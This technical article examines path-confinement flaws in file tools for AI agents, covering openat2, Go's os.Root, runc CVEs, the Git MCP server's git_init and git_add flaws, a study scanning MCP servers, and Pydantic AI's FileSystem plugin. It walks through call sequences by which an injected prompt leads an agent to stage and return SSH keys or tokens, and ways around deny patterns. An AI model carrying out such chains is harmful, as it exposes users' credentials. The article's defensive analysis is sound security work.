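renameat(dir, ".tmp-9f3c", dir, "report.txt");
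```

If another process replaces `out` with a symlink after the second line, the new file still goes into the original `out`. That process could also move the original `out` outside `/srv/job`, and the new file would end up there. An attacker gains little from this, since anyone able to do it can already move files between the two places.

The reference server can't adopt this pattern with its current tools because, as Neil points out, the Node.js file system API doesn't include the `openat` family of functions. The server would need a native add-on or a different language.

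Some Linux systems also block `openat2` with seccomp, a kernel feature that filters system calls. Seccomp can't inspect the structure that holds the call's flags. Sarai says in the recording that some administrators therefore prefer to block the whole call, in case a later version adds something they would want to forbid. A plugin on such a system should fall back to opening one path component at a time or refuse to start. Falling back to plain `open()` would silently bring back the race.

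Sarai's library libpathrs is meant to spare programmers these details. It offers the common operations (open, create, rename, delete) relative to a root handle, using `openat2` where it can and otherwise doing the lookup itself. The library is written in Rust and has interfaces for C, Go and Python, so a server built on MCP's Python kit could use it in place of `safe_join`. According to *pathrs 0.2.5*, Linux 6.8 is the oldest kernel with every feature the library uses for hardening.

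### Go's os.Root

Go has had a similar interface in its standard library since version 1.24, released in 2025. A file tool needs very little code to use it:

```go
root, err := os.OpenRoot("/srv/job")   // once, at startup
// ...
f, err := root.Open(requestedPath)     // on every call
```

`os.Root` gives the same results as `RESOLVE_BENEATH` for the five paths in the table. It accepts `..` as long as the path stays inside the root, and on Unix it resolves any symlink before applying the `..` that follows. The earlier trick with `latest/../job-old/report.txt` fails because `os.Root` checks `latest` instead of deleting it from the text.

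`os.Root` follows relative symlinks that stay inside the jail. A link from `in/current` to `../out` leads to `/srv/job/out`, but a link from the same place to `../../keys` causes an error. `os.Root` rejects every absolute link, so a link to `/srv/job/out` also causes an error, even though that directory is inside the jail. Someone who points a plugin at an existing project may have to replace a few links before everything in it opens. The package's source code (Go, 2024) also limits each lookup to eight symlinks.

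The first version of `os.Root` walked the path itself using the older `openat` calls, so it also works on kernels and Unix systems without `openat2`. Neil listed `openat2` as a future speed improvement, since opening a path with many components can be much slower through `os.Root` than through an ordinary open.

On Unix, the root handle follows the directory when someone renames it. If the user moves `/srv/job` away and creates a new directory with that name, a running plugin keeps working in the original directory. On Windows, nobody can rename or delete the directory while the handle is open. In Go programs compiled for a JavaScript environment, `os.Root` depends on Node.js functions and is open to the race.

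In Go 1.24, `os.Root` had methods to open, create, inspect and remove files and to make directories. Later versions added `ReadFile`, `WriteFile`, `Rename`, `MkdirAll`, `RemoveAll`, `Link`, `Symlink` and several methods that change permissions, owners and timestamps. `Symlink` needs care in a plugin because it doesn't check the link's target, so it can create a link inside the jail that points to `/srv/keys`. `os.Root` won't follow that link, but another tool working in the same directory might.

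### Four fixes in 2026

Go's developers disclosed at least four flaws in `os.Root` between February and July 2026, all narrower than those in the reference server.

The first concerned paths ending in `../`. `root.Open("../")` opened the parent of the root directory, according to DevGuard's *GO-2026-4403* (2026), which reproduces Go's records. It didn't give access to the files there, but a tool that lists directories could presumably have shown their names.

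A flaw in directory listings followed in March. According to OSV's *GO-2026-4602* (2026), a listing could return information about a file outside the root. The flaw exposed only metadata such as size and modification time, much like the apparent fault in the reference server's `list_directory_with_sizes`. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-27139* (2026) classifies it as a race that enables link following and lists Go 1.25.8 and 1.26.1 as the first fixed versions.

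The April flaw was a check-to-use race in `Root.Chmod`, which changes a file's permissions. The method checked whether its target was a link to somewhere outside the root, then made a system call meant to change the permissions without following links. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-32282* (2026) explains that Linux silently ignored that restriction, so another process could swap in a link between the check and the change. A plugin without a tool for changing permissions would have been affected only if it called `Chmod` internally.

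The July flaw was the most serious for an agent's file tools because it needed only a symlink and a slash. Go's *Vulnerability Report* (2026) states that `root.Open("symlink/")` opened the link's target even when it was outside the root. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-39822* attributes this to `O_NOFOLLOW`, which doesn't stop the kernel from following a link when the path ends in a slash. On Linux, a trailing slash also requires the target to be a directory, so `latest/` would have exposed a listing of `/srv/keys` but not the text of a file. Versions 1.25.12 and 1.26.5 fix the flaw, and a plugin written in Go should use nothing older.

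The February and July flaws don't justify going back to checking strings, but they do suggest a reason besides speed for Go to use `openat2` where it exists. The kernel enforces `RESOLVE_BENEATH` on the path the lookup actually takes, so it would block both `../` and `latest/`.

### What a root handle doesn't limit

Hard links defeat all of these interfaces, as the last row of the table shows, because the lookup for `copy.txt` never leaves the jail. A plugin can refuse any file whose link count is above one, and it can avoid a race by reading the count through the open handle. However, this also blocks legitimate files, because some package managers and local Git clones use hard links. Putting the root directory on its own filesystem is a firmer solution, because hard links can't cross filesystems.

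Mounts can also make outside files appear inside the jail. A bind mount makes a directory appear at a second place in the tree, and neither `os.Root` nor `RESOLVE_BENEATH` prevents access through it. Neil explains that `os.Root` protects against things an ordinary user can create, such as symlinks, while creating a bind mount requires root privileges. With `openat2`, a plugin can add `RESOLVE_NO_XDEV` to block access through bind mounts, but this also blocks mounts the owner wants, such as a data volume inside a project directory in a container.

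`os.Root` also doesn't block access to device files or the special files in `/proc`. This rarely matters for a project directory, but it does when someone runs an agent in a container and sets the plugin's root directory to "/", relying on the container as the jail. The root directory then includes `/proc/self/environ`, which contains the environment variables the server started with, often including API keys. `RESOLVE_NO_MAGICLINKS` doesn't help because `environ` isn't a link. A plugin can avoid device files and pipes by accepting only regular files and directories, but files in `/proc` can also count as regular files. It is simpler to choose a root directory that doesn't contain `/proc`.

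A root handle also does not limit reading or writing. In `openat2`, the `resolve` field restricts where a path may lead, and the separate `flags` field sets whether the file is opened for reading, writing or both. Code that holds the handle can pass either `O_RDONLY` or `O_RDWR`. In the notation of Huang and colleagues, the handle restricts the set of files T but leaves {read, write} available, subject to the account's permissions.

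The same is true of a Go `Root`, which has both `ReadFile` and `WriteFile`. However, Go provides a read-only view through `root.FS()`, which returns an object with methods to open, read, list and inspect files. These methods all open files with `O_RDONLY`. If a programmer gives the reading tools only this object, a mistake in one of them can't cause a write through `os.Root`. The package has no write-only view. `WriteFile` opens its file with `O_WRONLY`, but code that can call `WriteFile` on a `Root` can also call `ReadFile`.

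On Linux, a process that opens a file with `O_RDONLY` can reopen it for writing through `/proc/self/fd` if the account's permissions allow that. Sarai, in *libpathrs*, mentions attacks that reopen resources among the reasons for further kernel work on magic links. Reopening doesn't help a model that can only call the plugin's tools. An attacker who could run code inside the plugin's process could use it, but could open files by name anyway.

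### Container runtimes that still used path strings

Container runtimes had this problem before agents did. Docker, Podman and Kubernetes commonly use a program called runc to start containers. It often runs as root on the host, and it has to create directories, links and mounts in a file tree that came from somebody else's image. Sarai, a runc maintainer, writes in the abstract of a December 2025 talk, *Path Safety in the Trenches* (Sarai, 2025), that the most rewarding attacks on Linux container runtimes have generally involved the filesystem, often with the runtime as a confused deputy.

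His January 2026 slides list 14 vulnerabilities of the ordinary kind, from 2017 to 2025, in which someone swaps or moves part of a path. Two of them, both in runc, were published in November 2025. runc hides some sensitive files in `/proc` from a container by mounting the container's own `/dev/null` over them. In CVE-2025-31133, a second process replaced that `/dev/null` with a symlink to `/proc/sys/kernel/core_pattern`. runc followed the link and mounted the real `core_pattern` in the container with write access. When a process crashes, the kernel runs the program named in that file on the host with full privileges, so someone in the container could edit the file to escape. In CVE-2025-52565, the same kind of swap worked on the container's console device.

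Sarai separates this from what he calls "strict" path safety, where a program needs one exact file rather than any file inside the root. For example, runc applies a container's security profile by writing a line to a particular file in `/proc`. It used to check that the file it had opened belonged to `/proc`, but in CVE-2025-52881 an attacker redirected the write to a different file there. If that file was `/proc/1/sched`, the write did nothing, and the container started without its profile. Most file tools for agents need only the ordinary kind of safety, because an attacker who can swap files inside the jail could usually have changed their contents directly.

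After the November flaws, runc's maintainers moved most of its path handling to a Go version of libpathrs. In June 2026, Sarai announced in *CVE-2026-41579* that two functions in runc still built paths as strings when they set up `/dev`. An image whose `/dev` was a symlink could make runc delete a file called `ptmx` on the host, or create links there, limited to a fixed list of six. Sarai scored the flaw 3.3 out of 10, since none of this was likely to do much damage, and Docker users weren't exposed. The fix made the functions use handles instead.

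Anthropic's *ANT-2026-N6TD9MF6* describes how the flaw survived. The code that ran just before the two older functions used `RESOLVE_IN_ROOT` correctly. It followed the `/dev` link safely inside the image but left the link in place. The older functions then joined the root's path to `dev/` and let the kernel follow the link to the host. Anthropic credits the discovery to one of its unreleased models and rates the flaw high in severity. Sarai credits a reporter, Davias, with finding it first. The files-stdio server that Eve tested had the same pattern, with a sound check in one function and an unchecked lookup in another.

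Flatpak, which runs Linux desktop applications in sandboxes, had a similar sandbox escape in 2026 because one component passed untrusted path strings to a command designed for trusted callers. According to daily.dev's *how hard is it to open a file*, a summary of a developer's blog post, the fix replaced every path string in the chain of calls with a handle.

Sarai mainly proposes writing programs from the start with `openat2` or libpathrs for lookups and handles everywhere else. For runc, he wants a deeper audit of the remaining path-based code, a switch to Linux's newer, handle-based mount interface, and a written threat model, which the project has never had. For the kernel, he suggests a possible flag to reject `..` altogether, and a way to give `openat2` separate handles for the root and the starting directory. One handle currently serves as both, so a program can't resolve a path from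 `/srv/job/in` and let `..` reach `/srv/job` but no higher.

When someone at the January talk asked whether most projects that handle paths know about these problems, Sarai said no. In his experience, developers, including runc's, write a version that works and defends against a few attacks they have thought of. When someone reports another attack, they patch that case and leave the design unchanged.

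## The Git MCP server and a scan of 21,097 servers

The tools so far are all meant for working with files, but others read files while doing a different job. Two flaws in Anthropic's reference MCP server for Git, the version-control program, let a caller read almost any text file that the user could. PyPI's *mcp-server-git*, the package page for an affected version, lists eight tools, none of which takes a file name and returns the file. The description of `git_add` is "Adds file contents to the staging area", and the tool returns only a confirmation.

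A Git repository is a directory with a subdirectory called `.git`, where Git keeps copies of the files it tracks. Staging a file copies its contents into `.git`, ready for the next commit, a recorded snapshot. The tool `git_diff_staged` shows how the staged copies differ from the last commit. For a new text file, it shows the whole file.

### Creating a repository in any directory

The user can name one repository when configuring the server:

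```json
"args": ["mcp-server-git", "--repository", "/srv/job"]
```

Each tool also has an argument called `repo_path`, which the model fills in. Cyata discovered the flaw, and its *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* shows the code that handled these calls. The code opened whatever repository `repo_path` named and never compared it with `--repository`.

Most of the tools at least needed a repository to exist at that path, and a directory of SSH keys usually isn't one. `git_init` removed that obstacle because it could create a repository in any directory the server process could write to. An injected prompt could then get a private key in three calls:

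1. `git_init` with the path `/home/ana/.ssh` creates `/home/ana/.ssh/.git`.
2. `git_add` with the same path and the file name `id_rsa` copies the key into the new repository.
3. `git_diff_staged` returns the key, with each line marked as an addition.

Huang and colleagues describe this sequence. Cyata gives a shorter one, `git_init` followed by `git_log` or `git_diff`, but it probably omits a step, since a new repository has nothing to show until someone stages or commits a file. Cyata also notes that the flaw only brings the key into the model's context. The attacker needs another tool to send it out.

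The flaw is CVE-2025-68143. The developers removed `git_init` in version 2025.9.25 because the server is only for existing repositories, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-68143* (2025). The `--repository` setting still didn't restrict `repo_path`, so a caller could still read any repository on the disk. OSV's *CVE-2025-68145* describes the later fix, which resolves both paths, including symlinks, and compares them before any Git operation. Cyata recommends version 2025.12.18 or later.

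Cyata first reported the problem on 24 June 2025. Anthropic marked the report as informative the next day, reopened it in July after a second report with further findings, and accepted it in September.

### Staging a file from outside the repository

The other flaw, CVE-2026-27735, works even when `repo_path` names the right repository. Glama's *git_add* reproduces the old function:

```python
def git_add(repo, files):
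    if files == ["."]:
        repo.git.add(".")
    else:
        repo.index.add(files)
    return "Files staged successfully"
```

`repo.git.add` runs the ordinary Git program, which rejects paths outside the repository. `repo.index.add`, a function in the Python library GitPython, didn't check relative paths. The tool was therefore unsafe when it staged a file by name, but not when it staged everything. Huang and colleagues traced the fault to a GitPython function that returns a relative path without checking where it leads. The library then reads the file at that path and stores its contents in `.git`.

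Suppose `/srv/job` is a Git repository. Two calls are enough to read the token in `/srv/keys`:

| Call | Reads | Writes | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| `git_add` with `../keys/token` | `/srv/keys/token` | `/srv/job/.git` | a confirmation |
| `git_diff_staged` | `/srv/job/.git` | nothing | the token |

A perfect containment check on `git_diff_staged` would allow this call because the call reads only inside `/srv/job`. The escape happens in `git_add`, whose response contains nothing secret.

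The `git_init` attack has the same structure. Once `/home/ana/.ssh` is a repository, the later calls stay inside it, so a check against the new repository's root would miss the violation, as Huang and colleagues point out. In both flaws, a call that changes the disk makes a later read possible, so the earlier call needs the check. `git_init` had to compare its target with the user's workspace, and `git_add` has to check every entry in `files`.

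This also matters for a harness that approves reading tools automatically and asks the user about the rest. The user would see a routine-sounding request to stage a file, and the harness would return the file's contents on the next call without asking. Sorting tools into readers and writers by name would class `git_add` as a writer, although it can read any file it can stage.

The fix in version 2026.1.14 passes every path to the Git program. OSV's *GHSA-vjqx-cfc4-9h6v* (2026) lists all earlier releases as affected, including 2025.12.18, which already checked `repo_path`. The danger the advisory describes is that a later commit and push would copy the file to a remote server. The staged diff exposes the file without either step. GitHub rated the severity 6.4 out of 10, or medium, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-27735 Detail* (2026).

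According to *Git*, a copy of a newer README for the server, `--repository` is the only confinement the server offers. Without that setting, the server can read and write any repository the process can reach, but the README's sample configurations for the editors VS Code and Zed leave it out. If a user sets `--repository` to a subdirectory, the server allows access to the whole repository that contains it.

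Even inside the right repository, a Git server usually gives an agent access to the project's history as well as its current files. `git_show` returns a file as it stood at any past revision. If someone committed a password last year and has since deleted it, `git_show` could still return it, but a read-only plugin over the current files could not.

### Filesystem capability laundering

Huang and colleagues treat both Git flaws as filesystem capability laundering, in which a tool's reachable effects go beyond the justified ones. The full definition makes the justified set B depend on the deployment *d*, meaning the server's version, its launch configuration, the intended workspace and the initial state of the disk:

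Reach(t) ⊄ B(t; d)

For `git_add` in `/srv/job`, the pair (`/srv/keys/token`, read) is in Reach but not in B. If the user had installed a general file tool and authorised it for the whole disk, the same read would be justified and would not count as laundering.

B is the harder set to establish, because few developers state it. Huang and colleagues give the most weight to launch settings, documented roots and containment checks that the developers wrote themselves. A constant that names a storage directory is weaker evidence, because it shows where the tool normally keeps its files but doesn't prevent it from using other directories. A tool's name is weaker still, because a tool called `read_build_log` presumably reads build logs, but the name doesn't establish which directories it may open.

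To prove a leak, the researchers look for an argument *a* and a file *f* such that the call with *a* reads *f*, the read is outside B, and the response includes the contents of *f* word for word. For the Git flaws, they test a whole sequence of calls because `git_add` itself returns no contents.

### How the scan tests a tool

The researchers built MCP-FSD (Filesystem Scope Detection) to look for such tools. It catalogues servers from nine registries, starts those that run locally and requests a list of tools from each one. A language model then searches the source code for places where a path from the caller reaches a file operation.

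MCP-FSD passes a candidate on for testing if the code belongs to an MCP tool, the tool accepts something like a path, its response could plausibly contain file text, and the server runs locally over standard input and output. MCP-FSD excludes a tool that only reports a file's line count, because it can't reveal a planted credential.

For each remaining tool, the system infers a boundary from four kinds of evidence: the launch configuration, the path arguments in the schema, the tool's description, and any paths and access modes visible in the source. A language model drafts a policy from the first three. The system then widens the policy to cover what the source code needs and divides it into a read-write set A_rw and a read-only set A_ro. The inferred boundary is

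B̂ = (A_rw × {read, write}) ∪ (A_ro × {read})

For `git_add`, A_rw covers the workspace because staging writes to `.git`. A_ro covers the program's libraries and other dependencies. The system plants a fake credential outside both sets, since a location outside the workspace could still be in the read-only set.

A language model then varies the form of the malicious argument, starting from published examples of path traversal, until the tool returns the credential or the attempts run out. If an argument works, MCP-FSD resets the disk between three test runs:

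1. The attack runs without a sandbox, and the response must contain the credential.
2. An ordinary request runs inside a sandbox that enforces the inferred boundary, and it must succeed without a denial.
3. The attack runs again inside that sandbox, and the response must not contain the credential.

The sandbox, nono, uses Seatbelt, the sandboxing system in macOS. On the unpatched Git server, the first run returned the credential through a staged diff. The second run staged and displayed an ordinary file, and the third ended in a permission error.

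The second run matters because a sandbox that blocked every file would pass the third. Some attacks in the third run produced an empty or harmless response instead of an explicit denial. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that these responses don't show which system call the sandbox blocked.

### Flags and confirmed cases

The study's headline figures count different things, so they don't form one series:

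| Result | Out of | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 787 (16.4%) | 4,806 triaged servers | servers with signs of file access but no filesystem label |
| 2,818 (65.7%) | 4,292 servers with static results | servers in which the code scan reported a possible flaw |
| 144 (96.0%) | 150 confirmed cases | attacks that needed only a plain traversal path |
| 38 (25.3%) | 150 confirmed cases | attacks that defeated a check in the source code |

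The 787 servers may need file access for legitimate reasons. A memory server, for example, needs it to save its notes. But of the 4,806 servers, 2,131 showed signs of file access, and more than a third of those lacked a filesystem label, so users can't rely on the category to tell which servers can open files. However, a language model assigned both the labels and the signs of access, and the researchers had no independent set of answers to check this step against.

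The 2,818 servers are only suspected of being vulnerable. The code scan produced 10,304 findings in them, some of which concern code that handles web addresses and may never disclose a local file. In samples the researchers checked by hand, the classifier for gaps between a tool's contract and its effects had a precision of 99.5% on 300 tools, and the classifier for bypassable checks had a precision of 95.3% on 297 findings. These are good scores for code analysis, but they don't establish that an attack on a flagged server works.

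Only the 150 cases come from running attacks. In 136 of them, the planted credential appeared in the response during the first run but not during the third. In the other 14, the evidence was different, such as a side effect on the disk or the output of another program. Each case is one tool tested under one policy, so a server with several faulty tools can account for several cases, and dividing 150 by the number of servers wouldn't give the rate of vulnerable servers.

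All but six of the successful attacks needed only a plain path. Those six had to wrap the path in a valid document, such as a Word file or a Terraform configuration, so that the tool would parse the input and reach the file operation. All six were among the 38 attacks that defeated an existing check. The other 112 had no explicit check to defeat. A correct containment check would probably have stopped most of them, even if it left the check-to-use race open.

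In the code scan, by contrast, flawed checks, including the prefix comparison behind CVE-2025-53110, made up 61.6% of findings, and missing checks made up 36.4%. One faulty helper function can affect several tools but produce a single finding, while a repository with many similar tools can produce many findings. The researchers also chose which candidates to test. The two percentages therefore shouldn't be read as estimates of the same thing.

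Huang and colleagues link missing protection in Node.js servers to MCP's TypeScript SDK, which has no built-in function for keeping a path inside a directory. They suggest adding one. It would help with the plain paths that account for most confirmed cases, but it would have to return an open file, or at least a handle, to avoid the race condition that `safe_join` leaves in the Python SDK.

The servers that reached testing aren't a random sample. The researchers tried to start only 7,222 of the 21,097 servers catalogued. Python servers started 86.3% of the time, compared with 11.9% for Rust servers. Of the servers left after this step, 97% used Node.js or Python. One registry, PulseMCP, supplied 84% of the servers that started. The study didn't cover hosted services.

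A larger uncertainty is how often the inferred boundaries were correct, which Huang and colleagues did not measure. The system can count a legitimate read as a leak if the boundary is too narrow, or treat a real leak as permitted if it is too wide. The step that widens a policy to match the source code could also hide an overly broad tool. The Git cases are more certain because the user names a repository, but when a tool has only a vague description, a "confirmed" case is one where the tool crossed a boundary that a model inferred.

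The paper also claims that process isolation "reliably enforces least-privilege boundaries" without disrupting normal use. The 150 confirmed cases can't show that it does so reliably, because each had to pass all three runs to be counted, which would have excluded any case where the sandbox broke the tool or failed to stop the attack. The tests do show that a sandbox can contain many such flaws while at least one ordinary request still works.

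The study mostly leaves out writes because its main test only checks responses for file contents. The separate test of mcp-architect relied on the marker file. Finding write flaws at scale would require comparing the disk before and after each call. It is still unknown how common unauthorised writes, changes and deletions are among MCP servers. The researchers also reported that an attacker who controls the launch setting for where MCP's Memory server saves its data can use it to inject configuration. The maintainers merged a fix without assigning a CVE.

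The tests cover only call sequences that the researchers specified, so the scan could have missed other pairs like `git_add` and `git_diff_staged`. The paper is also unclear about whether its 13 reported findings include the two Git CVEs. It counts them among the 13 in one place and describes 13 additional findings in another. Both Git flaws have fixes, but the paper describes fixes or CVE numbers for the 13 as pending.

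### Declaring a scope for each tool

In the current Model Context Protocol specification, a tool definition has no field for the files a tool may use. It contains a name, a title, a description, icons, schemas for input and output, and annotations. Huang and colleagues propose adding an `fs_scope` field to each tool. The client would show the requested scope to the user before approval, then enforce the approved version on the server.

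They suggest the read-write and read-only sets as a possible format. For `git_add`, the definition might contain something like this:

```json
{
  "name": "git_add",
  "fs_scope": {
    "read_write": ["/srv/job/**"],
    "read_only": ["/usr/lib/python3/**"]
  }
}
```

If the client ran the server in a sandbox with these limits, a request to stage `../keys/token` would fail whether or not GitPython checked the path. Creating a repository in `/home/ana/.ssh` would fail too. A tool could still read a secret inside `/srv/job` or pass data to another tool through a file there.

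Enforcement would distinguish `fs_scope` from the existing annotations, which a server can set falsely. In a March post, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) ask whether each proposed annotation is a hint or a contract. They argue that if its value depends on being true, it belongs in the authorisation layer, the transport or the runtime.

An enforced `fs_scope` largely meets this objection, because the client doesn't have to trust the server's declaration. The sandbox blocks any call outside the declared scope, so a server can get broad access only by requesting it openly. Someone still has to judge that request, and if a user in a hurry approves access to the whole home directory, as may well happen, the sandbox will protect very little.

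The proposal also reverses the arrangement for roots, where the client suggests directories and the server may ignore them. *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging* (Van Gent, 2026) gives the server's freedom to ignore them as one reason roots are of limited use. `fs_scope` removes that freedom but could have the same adoption problem as roots, since it does nothing until clients enforce it. Clients already make little use of existing annotations. According to the March post, no MCP client lets users filter tools by annotation, and about 17% of users turn on GitHub's read-only mode, which the post calls the closest equivalent in production.

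The protocol's `_meta` field accepts custom entries, and the maintainers recommend it for trying out an idea before proposing it as a standard. An organisation that runs both the client and the servers could start now by putting a scope there and enforcing it, though ordinary clients would ignore the entry.

Most sandboxes also can't enforce a separate declaration for each tool, because they limit a whole process, and one process normally runs all of a server's tools. If `git_status` declares read access to a repository and `git_add` declares write access, the process needs both, and an attacker who exploits a flaw in `git_status` could use either. To keep the scopes separate, the client would have to run the tools in separate processes or start a new process for each call.

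The client also gets the scopes from a server that is already running. It could start the server under tight limits, read the list of tools, and then restart it with the scope the user approved.

The suggested format also cannot fully separate read access from write access. A tool may read every path it may write, so the two sets can describe a read-only tool but not a write-only one. `fs_scope` would need a third set to let a tool save reports in `/srv/job/out` without reading what is already there.

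## Pydantic AI's FileSystem plugin

Pydantic AI is a Python framework for building agents. Its companion package, Pydantic AI Harness, includes a file plugin called `FileSystem`. The reference MCP server gives every allowed directory the same rights, but `FileSystem` can make some files in a directory read-only and hide others. It runs inside the harness's process rather than in a separate server. The package is still on 0.x releases, so its interface may change.

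Pydantic's documentation lists eight default tools:

| Tool | What it does |
|---|---|
| `read_file` | returns text with line numbers and a content hash |
| `list_directory` | lists entries with their types and sizes |
| `search_files` | searches file contents with a regular expression |
| `find_files` | searches file names with a pattern such as `**/*.json` |
| `file_info` | returns metadata, including a link's target |
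| `write_file` | creates or overwrites a file |
| `edit_file` | replaces an exact piece of text |
| `create_directory` | creates a directory and any missing parents |

Two optional tools, `list_files` and `grep`, use the search program ripgrep where they can. No tool can delete files, move them, or create links, so the model can't plant a symlink through the plugin.

### The checks before a file opens

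The plugin works in a workspace, which is either a directory on the user's machine or a remote sandbox. Before any input or output, it does three things:

1. It resolves the path, including symlinks.
2. It tests whether the path lies inside `root_dir`, both as written and after resolution. By default, `root_dir` is the workspace's working directory.
3. It matches the path against three lists of patterns: allowed, denied and read-only.

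Let A, D and R be the sets of paths that match the three lists. If the allowed list is empty, A contains every path. For a path *p* inside the root directory, the rules are:

- read *p* if p ∈ A and p ∉ D
- write *p* if p ∈ A, p ∉ D and p ∉ R

The order of patterns within a list doesn't matter, and a denied pattern always overrides an allowed one. Under these rules, every writable path is also readable, so patterns alone can't make a file write-only. A programmer can come closer with the `tools` setting by registering `write_file` and leaving out every tool that reads.

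Patterns apply to the path relative to `root_dir`, and `*` also matches slashes, so `*.toml` covers `services/api/config.toml`. Denied and read-only patterns ignore case so that a model can't get around a rule for `.git` by asking for `.GIT` on a case-insensitive filesystem.

These two lists also apply to a symlink's target, so a link called `notes.txt` doesn't expose a hidden `.env`. The documentation doesn't describe the same check for the allowed list. If that list contains only `*.py`, a link called `notes.py` that points to `notes.md` would apparently give access to `notes.md`. For a tree that may contain links, denying the sensitive files is safer than relying on an allowed list.

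The reference server's separate branch for new files caused the worse of its two flaws. According to an earlier edition of Pydantic's documentation, the plugin resolves paths with Python's `os.path.realpath`. Unlike the Node.js function, `os.path.realpath` doesn't fail on a missing file by default. It resolves the part of the path that exists and returns the rest unchanged, so the plugin needs no separate branch for new files. A dangling link into the `LaunchAgents` directory resolves to a path in that directory, which fails the containment check.

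The plugin checks every entry in a directory listing or search, as well as the starting path. It doesn't enter a directory whose real location is outside the root, and it filters all the paths that ripgrep prints before passing them to the model. This would have stopped the leak that Eve found in files-stdio. A listing may still show the name of a link that leads outside the root. The allowed list doesn't apply to the starting directory, because a pattern such as `*.py` would never match a directory and every listing would fail.

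All of this depends on the workspace's ability to resolve symlinks. If the storage backend can't resolve them, the plugin checks only the path's text. That is enough for an object store, which has no symlinks, but not for an ordinary disk.

The check-to-use race remains, as Pydantic's documentation states. The earlier edition describes how `write_file` handled a smaller problem better. It opened its target and used the open file handle to check that the target was a regular file before emptying it, so a named pipe swapped in at the last moment couldn't stall the tool. The plugin still checked the file's location through a path string.

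Other frameworks have gone further. CleverThis' *feat(agents): symlink-safe sandbox file access closing TOCTOU window* (2026), a change merged in August, aims to close the same gap in file tools that called `realpath` and then `open`. Pydantic, which called the toolset "sandboxed" in the earlier edition, now instead calls the checks "a guardrail, not isolation" and recommends a sandbox workspace to anyone who needs isolation.

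### Content hashes

Suppose the agent reads `src/app.py`, and the user fixes a bug in the file while the model is still working on its own version. If the model then calls `write_file`, it erases the user's fix.

To prevent this, `read_file` returns a hash, a short fingerprint of the file's contents, which the model can pass back as `expected_hash` when it writes. If that hash doesn't match the current file's hash, the plugin rejects the write and prompts the model to read the file again. This is called optimistic concurrency control because the plugin doesn't lock the file and checks for conflicts only when the model writes.

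The plugin hashes the whole file, even when the model reads only fifty lines. A change anywhere in the file therefore causes a refusal, which is right for `write_file` because it replaces the whole file.

The hash argument is optional, so a model that omits it can still overwrite the user's fix. Even without a hash, `edit_file` is safer because it works on the current text and requires the old passage to match exactly once, so a fix elsewhere in the file survives. If the model sends several replacements at once, the plugin writes the file only when all of them match.

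Hashes protect against accidents but not attacks, because a model following injected instructions can read the file, get its current hash and pass the check when it overwrites the file. Pydantic suggests turning hashes off when the agent is the only writer, because they add tokens to every read and write. In a write-only plugin, a hash check can also reveal something about a file the caller can't read.

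### Cancelling a change

The program that runs the agent can register a listener for `FileChangeRequestedEvent`. The plugin sends this event before it writes a file, edits one or creates a directory, and the listener can stop the change:

```python
@agent.on_event(FileChangeRequestedEvent)
async def guard_tests(ctx, change):
    if change.path.startswith('tests/'):
        change.cancel('Ask a person before changing tests.')
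```

If the listener cancels, the disk stays unchanged and the model receives the reason as the tool's result. If the listener raises an error, the whole run stops.

The event comes after the path checks and the hash comparison, so a listener can only approve changes that the rules already permit. A person may take minutes to answer, and the tree can change in that time. After the listener returns, the plugin resolves and checks the path again. It also re-reads the file and refuses to write if the contents differ from what the listener received. This shortens the race window to its usual length but doesn't remove it.

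The event contains a diff between the current and proposed text, which a program could show to a person for approval. The plugin cuts the diff at 8,192 characters and skips it if either version is longer than 32,768 characters. It also skips the diff when the old version's line count multiplied by the new version's exceeds 65,536. Even a one-word change to a 300-line file exceeds this limit, since 300 × 300 = 90,000, so the listener receives two file headers and no changed lines.

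In practice, the event for an edit to any file longer than about 256 lines omits the diff and sets a flag called `truncated`. A listener that relies on the diff should cancel flagged changes or take the new text from the tool call's arguments. Otherwise, an approval prompt may show only the file's name.

### A workspace with read-only configuration and a hidden .env

Suppose `/srv/job` now holds a small project with a `config.toml`, a `.env` file containing API keys, some code in `src/app.py`, and a symlink from `notes.txt` to `.env`. The agent may edit the code and read the configuration, but it shouldn't see the keys. This configuration expresses that:

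```python
agent = Agent(
    'anthropic:claude-opus-5-5',
    capabilities=[
        LocalWorkspace('/srv/job'),
        FileSystem(
            denied_patterns=['**/.env', '**/.env.*'],
            read_only_patterns=[
                '*.toml',
                '**/.git', '*.pem', '*.key', '**/secrets*',
                '**/.pydantic-ai-harness/**',
            ],
        ),
    ],
)
```

The denied patterns are necessary because the default settings block writes to `.env` but not reads, so `read_file('.env')` returns any secrets in the file. Pydantic itself gives leaked `.env` secrets as one reason for the plugin.

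The last five read-only patterns repeat the plugin's defaults because a custom list replaces the default one. If the list contained only `*.toml`, the agent could write to `.git` and install a hook, a script that Git runs on events such as a commit. The older default for environment files was `.env`, which matches only at the top of the tree, so it did not cover a second file at `apps/api/.env`.

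Here are four calls under this configuration:

| Call | Deciding rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `read_file('config.toml')` | read-only patterns don't affect reads | returns the text and a hash |
| `edit_file('src/app.py', ...)` | no pattern matches | changes the file unless a listener cancels |
| `write_file('config.toml', ...)` | `*.toml` is read-only | refuses, sends no event |
| `read_file('notes.txt')` | the link's target matches `**/.env` | refuses |

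The plugin returns each refusal to the model as a request to try again. After a set number of consecutive failures with one tool, the run fails, which puts some limit on guessing. But a success resets the count, so a model that reads one permitted file after each refused one can keep guessing indefinitely.

The configuration hides `.env` only from the file tools. Pydantic's `Coder` bundle for coding agents includes a shell, whose commands Pydantic describes as unrestricted. With `LocalWorkspace`, the agent could run `cat .env` there. Even without a shell, the agent can edit `src/app.py` to print the keys the next time somebody runs it. A hard link to `.env` under another name also bypasses the patterns, though something other than the plugin would have to create it.

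### Hiding the writing tools

Setting `read_only=True` makes the whole plugin read-only and removes the three writing tools from the list given to the model. The model may still try to call one, since a name such as `write_file` might have appeared in an earlier conversation, its training data or an injected prompt.

In Pydantic AI, a call to a tool that isn't available at the current step fails. The framework's code, reproduced on Glama, looks up the name among the tools available at that step. If the name isn't there, the model gets the message "Unknown tool name" and a list of valid names. Filtering out a tool blocks calls to it because the harness uses the same list to execute calls.

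An MCP server doesn't necessarily work this way, because `tools/list` and `tools/call` are separate requests. A server can leave `write_file` out of its answer to the first and still carry it out on the second. The program native-mcp includes a filesystem server with a `--read-only` flag:

```
native-mcp filesystem --read-only /etc
```

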